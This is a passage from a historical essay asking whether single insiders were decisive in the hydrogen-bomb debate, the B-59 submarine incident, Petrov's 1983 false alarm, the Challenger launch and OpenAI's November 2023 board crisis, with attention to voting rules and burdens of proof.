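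In York's hypothetical scenarios, the Soviet test of 1953 alarms Washington and sets off a crash programme. The actual American programme took 33 months from Truman's announcement to the first test. York expected the hypothetical programme to be at least as quick, because it would have had better computers, more theoretical work to build on and wider support.

| | First American hydrogen bomb test | First Soviet hydrogen bomb test |
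|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York concluded that the delay would have been safe. Even in the worst case, the Soviet Union would have led by a few months, and turning a first test into a large stock of weapons usually takes years. The United States also had more production capacity and many more atomic bombs.

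Strauss thought the opposite, writing that there was no reason to believe the United States would have had time to catch up if it had waited for a successful Soviet test. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" and finds York persuasive on the technical question, but he raises a political objection that York's calculation leaves out. A president who had renounced the weapon and then had to announce that the Soviets had something like it would have suffered terrible damage, however safe the country really was.

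The difference between York's two alternatives depends on how much the Soviets learned from the American test of 1952. York thought the test showed them that a much better method existed, and that they may have got clues from its fallout. Soviet weapon designers, including Andrei Sakharov, later said they got nothing useful from the fallout. If so, York's worst case becomes somewhat more likely, although knowing that the Americans had succeeded may still have spurred the Soviets on. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. That counts heavily against the six advisers' hope of setting an example, but less against York's argument, which never assumed that the Soviets would follow one.

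York's argument is mostly about what the United States would have lost by waiting. In both alternatives it still builds the hydrogen bomb, about three years later than it did. He thought the delay might have allowed Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, to agree on a ban, but he put the chance at much less than even. By his own estimate, then, persuading Truman in January 1950 would most likely have delayed the American bomb by a few years.

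### Different people, different causes

The two famous reversals, Bethe's and Oppenheimer's, came after Truman had decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, so neither can have caused his decision. They also had different causes. Bethe first agreed to help during the Korean War, when the bomb still looked unworkable, so technical success can't explain his change of mind. Oppenheimer changed his mind only after the Teller–Ulam design appeared, although the war had begun months earlier. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 made everyone consider whether to build the bomb, but it led Strauss to support the project and Conant to oppose it.

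Conant's influence is the best evidence in this case for the view that individuals decide outcomes. The Soviet test was a strong reason to build the Super, yet within about a week he led most of an eminent committee to oppose it. But the committee had no veto. If it had, those eight people would have stopped the programme in October 1949, at least until Congress or the president took the veto away. Their report may have slowed the decision by a few weeks.

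The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed is the least explored possibility. Bundy reworked it as a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which each side could have checked from outside the other's territory. He found no sign that anyone asked the two physicists to elaborate or that anyone presented the idea to Truman as a separate choice, and neither government raised the subject with the other. Rabi and Fermi did not press it. Oppenheimer understood it and could have been its most persuasive advocate, but he signed the other annex. A serious offer might still have failed, and Sakharov's opinion of Stalin suggests that it would have. Soviet records of how Stalin and his advisers discussed Truman's announcement would be the best evidence of whether they would have considered such an offer.

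## One person's yes or no under pressure: 1962, 1983 and the Challenger launch

The argument over the hydrogen bomb lasted for months, so people had time to consult friends and change their minds. Three other insiders had between a few minutes and half an hour to decide. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, helped restrain a submarine captain who may have been about to fire a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, decided that a warning of American missiles was false. In 1986 Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol, withdrew his objection to launching the space shuttle Challenger, and its seven crew members died the next morning.

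In 1962, in 1983 and before the Challenger launch, each man was part of a procedure that determined how much his answer counted, and that procedure may deserve most of the credit or blame. People tend to credit the first two outcomes to good character and blame the third on a failure of nerve, which would imply that a different person in the same place might well have produced a different outcome.

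### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships surrounded one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had explained these signals to Moscow, but the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders said they never received the message. The air inside B-59 was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow.

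In the best-known version of what followed, three officers had privately agreed to fire the torpedo only if all of them voted for it, and Arkhipov cast the only vote against. Michael Krepon told it this way in Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), but warned that oral history is only as reliable as people's memories. In a later review for Arms Control Wonk, *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he noted that a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy does not confirm the vote.

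Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, doesn't mention a vote either. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes Savitsky losing his temper while the submarine was still underwater, ordering the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouting that they would sink the Americans and die. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

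Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced in the dark and American aircraft had flown low over it, firing their guns close by. The National Security Archive (2022) summarises the account he gave the historian Svetlana Savranskaya ten years earlier. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. According to Ketov, Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

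Two more officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, left accounts that Plokhy used. According to Peace News's retelling of them, Savitsky twice ordered the torpedo made ready, once underwater and once after surfacing. The second time, Arkhipov saw a lamp on the American destroyer Cony flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Plokhy writes that Leonenko, who was responsible for the torpedo launchers, passed on the order to prepare for firing. This is hard to reconcile with Ketov's claim that the order went no further than Savitsky.

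Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, at a 1997 conference in Moscow. His talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, leaves out both the nuclear torpedo and his own part. He said that an aircraft's searchlights had blinded the men on the bridge, and that the captain could not give orders until he could see that the gunfire was missing them. Arkhipov plainly wanted to protect the navy's reputation, as he accused the newspaper that broke the story of defaming Soviet commanders. But he was the only one of these witnesses who had been on the tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Burr and Blanton (2002) reported in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, so Ketov seems to have changed his mind or become more willing to talk.

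It is also unclear whose consent Savitsky needed. Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Ketov's memory of an admiral's instructions to the captains before they left. They could use the nuclear torpedo if an attack made a hole in the hull below the waterline, if gunfire made one above it, or if Moscow ordered them to. The admiral also suggested that they use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. None of this required a second officer to agree, but a designated officer slept beside each torpedo and held the only keys. On another submarine, B-130, the officer responsible for the weapon's security told the captain that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Savranskaya has said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky, according to an account published by the National Security Archive.

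If she is right, Arkhipov had a veto, and so did Maslennikov, whom hardly anyone remembers. If no such rule existed, Arkhipov could rely only on persuasion and his standing as chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Either way, the crew had the means to fire. In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, the sociologist Glaeser (2025) distinguishes the ability to use a nuclear weapon from the formal authority to do so, and argues that the submarine crews received the ability when they left port because headquarters could not count on reaching them later.

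A rule requiring two more officers to agree would have helped less than it seems, because all three men had endured the same heat, noise and silence from Moscow, which could have pushed them toward the same decision. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov saved the situation because he was still standing where he could see the American lamp, which gave him information Savitsky lacked. Another reasonably calm officer in the same spot might have done the same.

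Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, used eyewitness interviews and newly declassified documents from both sides. She concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons. Her findings support the view that the danger was real and came from circumstances as much as from one captain's temper, but they do not establish that Arkhipov's vote prevented a war.

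The historian Martin Sherwin went much further in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, writing that the world avoided nuclear war because chance had put Arkhipov on that particular submarine. Yet Ketov, in the passage Sherwin quotes, gives two reasons, a delay in diving and Arkhipov's prudence. Without the delay, Arkhipov might not have had time to call Savitsky back, and without the apology from the Cony, he might have had nothing reassuring to tell him. It is also uncertain whether firing the torpedo would have led to a world war, although Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense at the time, said thirty years later that American forces would have answered a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

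The other three submarines allow a rough comparison, since each carried a nuclear torpedo but did not have Arkhipov aboard. The captain of B-130 ordered his torpedoes prepared, apparently to impress his political officer, but told his subordinates he did not intend to use the nuclear one, "because we would go up with it if we did." Alexander Mozgovoi, the Russian journalist who first published Orlov's story, told the Southeast Missourian that Savitsky was the only one of the four commanders to consider using a weapon without authorisation. Most captains in that position probably would not have fired. If Savitsky was the exception, there is a fair case that Arkhipov was pivotal, but it rests on conflicting memories of Savitsky's order. The Russian records of the operation, which are still secret, might show what Savitsky ordered and whose agreement he needed.

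### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in the bunker south of Moscow where Petrov was on duty. A new satellite system reported a missile launch in the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite was watching Montana's missile fields from a very low angle, which its designers had chosen to keep background light out of its infrared sensors. Around the autumn equinox, however, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors, where it looked like rocket exhaust.

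Petrov reasoned that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites, and that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radars could have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, so they could only confirm his judgement after he had made it.

Accounts differ on what he did next. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". One of them, Pavel Podvig, later wrote in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that Petrov looked for visual confirmation of the launches, found that the alarm was false and reported this to the next command centre. The difference matters because the computer may already have sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. If it had, silence from Petrov would have left his superiors with an unexplained alarm,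 whereas his report would have given them a reason to discount it.

Podvig's description of Soviet procedure makes it hard to believe the most dramatic version of the story, in which Petrov alone stood between the alarm and a nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word "LAUNCH" on his screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation, but Podvig describes several steps between an alarm and a launch order. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces would normally have assessed the alarm, and then the General Staff would have had to validate it. A duty officer would next have arranged a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could have issued a preliminary command,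 which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then have waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to fire.

Soviet planners had considered launching on warning alone but rejected it in the late 1960s, because Soviet radars were too far from the United States to give leaders much time and the planners expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) therefore considers it certain that someone above Petrov would have recognised the alarm as false, and that nobody would have launched missiles even if the alarm had been believed.

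"Certain" is probably too strong. Podvig himself says that the procedure technically allowed a launch on the warning system alone, though this would have been extremely risky, and that most of what outsiders know about such incidents comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Relations with the United States were also unusually tense that autumn. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the next officer would have had his confirmation as part of the evidence, so the later checks would not have been fully independent of his mistake. But the radars were independent of both Petrov and the satellites, and they would have continued to detect no missiles.

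Chatham House argues more cautiously that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command. Petrov may have been pivotal in preventing that command, which would itself have been serious at such a time, but he was much less likely to have been pivotal in preventing a war.

He still needed courage to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong, because the system's designers were proud that a computer assessed the signals instead of a person. He believed that the investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat because they did not want to admit that the equipment had gone into service too soon. As for whether another officer would have done the same, false alarms were common, so others on duty must have dealt with them too, although this one seems to have been more serious than most. The General Staff's logs for that night, if they survive, could show how far the alarm had travelled before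 his report arrived and whether anyone had started to set up the conference call.

### The night before Challenger

Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold and takes longer to fill a gap. On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the Florida launch site was well below freezing overnight, and the company's engineers in Utah expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past the first of the two seals. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had seen the soot from that leak, and in July 1985 he had written to Lund that a failure of the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

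That evening Thiokol's engineers presented their case by telephone to NASA officials in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Lund recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, objected that the data did not show a clear effect of temperature, since gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. He also complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule the night before a launch. "My God, Thiokol," he said, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

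Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again for the managers, with photographs and a sketch of the joint, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so Joseph Kilminster, one of the four, signed it and faxed it from Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

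### Two explanations of the reversal

In June 1986, the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly agreed, blaming "intense customer intimidation" in *Ethical Decisions* (1987), his account of the disaster.

Both also thought that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. Boisjoly told the commission that contractors at a normal flight review had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, asked Lund why he seemed to have changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund answered that Marshall had never before made Thiokol prove that it wasn't ready. He said the managers had tried to prove that the booster would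 fail and could not.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that customer pressure alone did not explain the launch. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied it, judged it tolerable and let the next mission fly. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted and usually found it similar enough to accept again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Reviewers approved each step through the official procedure, so nobody had to break a rule, and Thiokol's engineers repeatedly signed off on the joint themselves.

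According to Vaughan, the established view by 1986 was that the joint was an acceptable risk, and anyone who disagreed needed numbers. Boisjoly had few, and when NASA officials asked him to quantify his worry, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". The engineers had also weakened their case by recommending launch for earlier flights with the same joint. The Marshall officials had not heard Thiokol's private discussion, so when the company came back on the line with a new recommendation, many of them could honestly believe that the engineers had changed their minds.

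Better evidence existed than the engineers' charts, which concentrated on flights that had suffered damage, both warm and cold. Leaving out the undamaged flights was the same mistake as judging resignations only by the ones people remember. The commission later added those flights and found damage on all four launches with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the 7 damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 0.3 per cent. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing temperature after seeing the results, but it might have satisfied people who were asking for numbers.

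Vaughan explains why the engineers' argument failed better than she explains why Lund gave way when he did. Earlier that evening, the same organisation, with the same history, had recommended against launching. Lund's data did not change during the half-hour discussion, but since the recommendation he had heard Mulloy's and Hardy's reaction, followed by Mason's request. The commission's explanation fits that timing better. The two explanations overlap, because the commission also found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks, apparently because earlier flights had survived them. Thiokol had accepted damage for years, which probably made its objection hard to defend when an unhappy customer challenged it.

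### If Lund had said no

Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company had a veto in practice. It is less clear that Lund had one, because Mason outranked him and could have sent the recommendation without him. But Mason asked for Lund's agreement, which suggests he wanted it, and a launch recommendation that the head of engineering opposed would have been awkward to defend to NASA. A firm refusal from Lund would probably have stopped the launch that morning, so he is the most likely of the three men to have been pivotal.

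A refusal to launch might have delayed Challenger by only a few days. The weather would have warmed up, and Thiokol's limit of 53°F would have allowed another launch as cold as the one that had frightened Boisjoly. The engineers had taken that limit from the coldest flight that had returned, not from a test showing that the joint was safe at that temperature. Thiokol had begun to look for a better design, but progress was slow. In October 1985 one of its engineers, Robert Ebeling, began a memo with the word "HELP!" and complained that people were delaying the team working on the seals in every possible way. NASA planned 15 shuttle flights for 1986, and a similar accident could have happened on one of them or on a cold morning the next winter.

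On the other hand, a refusal from Lund would have forced Marshall to explain the cancelled launch to the officials at the top of NASA's launch chain. Those officials did not know that Thiokol had first advised against flying or that its engineers still objected, because Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, had not told them. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. Once told, they might have ordered a proper study of how cold affected the O-rings. It is doubtful that they would have grounded the shuttle while Thiokol redesigned the joint, since NASA had already kept flying through several years of reports about damaged seals.

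### Consent, time and proof

| | B-59, 1962 | Petrov, 1983 | Challenger, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent the dangerous act needed | Disputed: perhaps the captain alone, perhaps two other officers as well | The top political and military leaders | NASA's launch officials, who in practice wanted Thiokol's approval |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Minutes | About 30 minutes in private, the night before |
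| Who had to prove what | The captain needed an order from Moscow or a damaged hull | The alarm stood until someone rejected it, but a launch normally required proof of an attack | The engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe |
| Who could overrule the person | The captain, unless he needed Arkhipov's consent | At least three levels of command | Mason |

Time pressure does not explain the difference in outcomes. Lund had the most time and could have asked for more, since delaying the Challenger launch another day would have done no serious harm. Arkhipov and Petrov had only minutes, and both judged correctly.

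The burden of proof explains more. A Soviet officer who wanted to launch missiles in 1983 needed evidence that an attack was happening, so doubt favoured waiting, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it favoured going ahead. Lund was not sure that the booster would fail, and the usual rule would not have required him to be. The reversal made the wrong answer much easier to give, though Lund was still responsible because he could have insisted on the usual rule. Some people resisted anyway, including McDonald, who kept arguing with the NASA officials in Florida after Thiokol had changed its recommendation. But NASA needed only one signature from the company, and it already had Kilminster's.

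## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive. They had the formal authority to dismiss him, and investors had no vote. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that three of the four would leave the board. One of the three, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had changed sides the day before.

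The crisis is a test of whether formal authority holds when one of the people who share it changes sides. If individuals decide such disputes, Sutskever may have decided this one twice, first by voting to remove Altman and then by disavowing the removal. Another view is that circumstances decide them, so OpenAI's staff and its main investor, Microsoft, would have brought Altman back whoever sat on the board. A third view is that rules determine when one person can change the outcome. It allows a more exact prediction, because one can work out from the bylaws when Sutskever's vote could have made a difference.

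The best evidence comes from the federal lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped to fund. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. At the trial in the spring of 2026, jurors watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer during the crisis. Fortune (2026) reported that they also heard from two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier and answering questions chosen by each side's lawyers. The text messages are better evidence than this testimony because people wrote them during the crisis.

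### Four votes out of six

OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, and the charity's board had the final say over both. The board's six members were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and three people from outside the company. The outsiders were Toner, who worked on technology policy; McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

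OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) filed with California's attorney general, let a majority of the directors remove a colleague in writing, without a meeting or warning. Altman and Brockman would have objected, so removing them required the votes of all four other directors, and any one of the four could have blocked it.

Dismissing a chief executive was harder to do quietly. The board could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing, and a meeting required 48 hours' notice to everyone, including Altman. The four could avoid giving notice by first removing Altman and Brockman as directors. They would then be the whole board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive if all four signed. If they took this route, any one of them could have stopped the plan at either step.

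The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI had nine at the start of 2023, so it had presumably amended that limit and may have changed other provisions too.

The board's reduction from nine directors to six explains much of the timing. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not been feasible, and he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left during 2023. Removal by a board of nine needed five votes, so the four directors who signed in November would have been one short.

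Zilis might have been the fifth. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field) reports her testimony that the entire board had voiced extreme concern when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board. She also questioned a possible deal with Helion, an energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Sutskever may have misjudged her, or she may have had doubts about Altman without wanting him removed.

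The six remaining directors could not agree on new board members. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes depositions in which Toner blamed Altman for part of the deadlock. Some directors wanted to add an AI safety expert, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds. In April 2023 he suggested that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, but the idea lapsed after Toner questioned it.

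That October, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at least at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously go. Removing Toner would have taken four votes, and McCauley's would have been the fourth if Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all in favour.

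Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern's argument that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. But Altman would have had that majority only if Sutskever sided with him. Sutskever would have had the deciding vote on a board of five, with Altman and Brockman on one side and D'Angelo and McCauley on the other, and for a year he had wanted Altman out.

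The table gives the votes each decision needed if every director took part.

| Decision | Directors in office | Votes needed | What Sutskever's vote could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Altman, 2022 | 9 | 5 | Nothing, if only three others agreed with him |
| Remove Altman, 16 November 2023 | 6 | 4 | Block it |
| Appoint another chief executive, 19 November | 4 | 3 | Nothing, if the other three agreed |
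| Restore Altman, 20–21 November | 4 | 3 | Nothing, unless two others joined him |

The other three directors needed Sutskever's vote on Thursday to remove Altman, so if he had changed his mind on Wednesday, he would have saved Altman's job by himself. He gave up this veto by voting for the removal, and by Monday the other three could outvote him at any meeting.

### A memo that relied on one colleague

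Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. After some discussion, the outside directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

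Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever fully believed her and repeated her accounts of what other people had told her without checking with those people. In the memo, he accused Altman of misrepresenting a company lawyer's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to the company lawyer, and at his deposition he did not know whether the review had taken place. He had also suggested several colleagues the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of no discussion about approaching them. When a lawyer at the deposition asked why he hadn't spoken to them himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, but he did not say he had learned any facts that changed his view of Altman.

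The outside directors also had grievances that did not depend on Murati. McCauley agreed that six issues had contributed to the firing. The directors knew about the GPT-4 Turbo dispute from screenshots, but they had experienced some of the others themselves, including Altman's failure to tell them before ChatGPT's release and what they saw as his delays in adding a safety expert to the board. Toner had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Still, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati may have been nearly as important to the removal as the directors who voted for it, because she and Sutskever, two of the company's most senior people, confirmed what the outside directors had only partly seen.

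Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email. He said that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." The fear was reasonable, because Sutskever and the three outside directors could not remove Altman if he won over any one of them.

The secrecy protected the vote but left the directors with few allies afterwards. They had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for the news, and had not agreed on an account of their reasons that Murati was willing to defend. Sutskever had expected employees not "to feel strongly either way". He testified that an inexperienced board had rushed the process, and at the trial he added that the board had received poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm WilmerHale, which later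 reviewed the removal for OpenAI, found that the board had not realised that firing Altman would destabilise the company and had not let him answer its concerns.

### From Friday noon to Tuesday night

Shortly before noon in California on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman, whom they had removed from the board, resigned as president within hours, and three senior researchers also resigned. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting.

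The company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting it happen could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembered her putting it more directly, and said that he definitely disagreed in those circumstances. On Saturday the directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, but then let a deadline pass.

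That weekend the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy with the idea, while the other three board members were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. So Sutskever already disagreed with his colleagues about whether OpenAI had to survive as a separate company before he publicly changed sides.

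On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, starting that evening according to Field. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. Altman also offered to "just walk away if that helps". Murati told him that things were going very badly and that the board wanted a new chief executive that night. The board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Field dates this exchange to about 2:30 on Monday morning, but the timestamps may be from another time zone, since OpenAI had named Shear by Sunday night in California.

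Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. In a letter, OpenAI employees then threatened to follow them there unless the directors resigned. Murati's name came first. At about five on Monday morning Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and when the letter became public soon afterwards, his name was on it too. About 500 employees had signed by then, and about 745 of 770 eventually did.

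The negotiations ended late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but he and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation. D'Angelo stayed on a temporary board with Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

The order of events rules out some explanations. Microsoft's job offer cannot have caused Murati to change sides, because she was already working for Altman's return on Sunday. D'Angelo was looking for a compromise before both the offer and Sutskever's apology. Sutskever publicly changed sides after Murati's efforts, D'Angelo's search for a compromise and Microsoft's offer, when hundreds of his colleagues had already signed the employee letter.

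### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever has consistently said under oath that he reversed his position because he feared for the company. In his deposition, he said he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". At the trial, he said, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," CTech reported. He called the attempt a "Hail Mary", according to Observer.

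He also had a great deal of money at stake. A message from OpenAI's chief operating officer during the crisis implies that he held about $4 billion of OpenAI shares, and by May 2026 his holding was worth around $7 billion. He denied having worried about losing it. Owning just as many shares had not stopped him from signing the dismissal on Thursday, but he did not expect a revolt then. By Monday he stood to lose both his life's work and his fortune if the company collapsed, so his behaviour can't show which loss troubled him more.

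Sutskever's vote alone could not have restored Altman, because two more directors had to agree. His signature on the staff petition may still have helped, because he had started the case against Altman and was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI. Once he apologised, the staff faced three outside directors. Early on Monday Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked whether it was real this time, she answered that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed the petition.

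If Sutskever had kept quiet on Monday, the letter would have had one name fewer, and Microsoft's offer would still have stood. The board would have been united in public, and some researchers who admired him might have hesitated to leave. That could have given the directors a few more days, but it is hard to see how it would have won back the several hundred people who had already signed. His reversal seems to have been more a result of the revolt than its cause, though it probably hastened the end of the crisis.

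### Murati's part

Murati had no vote, but she was interim chief executive when the staff were deciding whom to believe. In recorded testimony played in court on 6 May 2026, she said that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She stood by these criticisms, which she said were entirely about management. But she testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after Altman was fired, and that the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process.

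On this account Murati may not have reversed at all, because someone can complain about a manager without wanting the board to dismiss him overnight. Two pieces of evidence count against this reading. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She also accepted the interim post on Friday, although she may have done so only because somebody had to run the company.

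Toner's account of Murati is much less sympathetic. Murati had told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could legitimise their decision. Toner thought Murati had failed to see that this was partly her own job, saying she was waiting on the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati also seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the firing.

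Toner has a reason to spread the blame for a decision that led to the loss of her seat, just as Murati has a reason to blame the process. But Toner's point about what the staff knew is a good one. Employees saw four directors dismiss a popular leader without explaining why, and did not know that Murati, the company's technology chief, had supplied most of the evidence. If Murati had told them on Friday, many might have waited before taking sides. Instead, her name headed the letter, so anyone who privately doubted Altman could see that the most senior executive still in office wanted him back.

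Murati's choice therefore came earlier than Sutskever's and could have influenced more people. Her support for Altman may not have been decisive, because other executives were also demanding his return and one of them could have headed the letter. But none of them could have defended the firing with the same authority, since she had seen the conduct that the memo described. Nobody gave the staff reasons for the firing that weekend, and a different choice by Murati might have changed the outcome only if they would have listened to such reasons.

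### The staff, their shares and Microsoft

Nearly 97% of employees signed the letter, but not necessarily because they admired Altman. Colleagues could see who had signed, and Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Some were angry about the unexplained firing, and some may have signed because everyone around them had.

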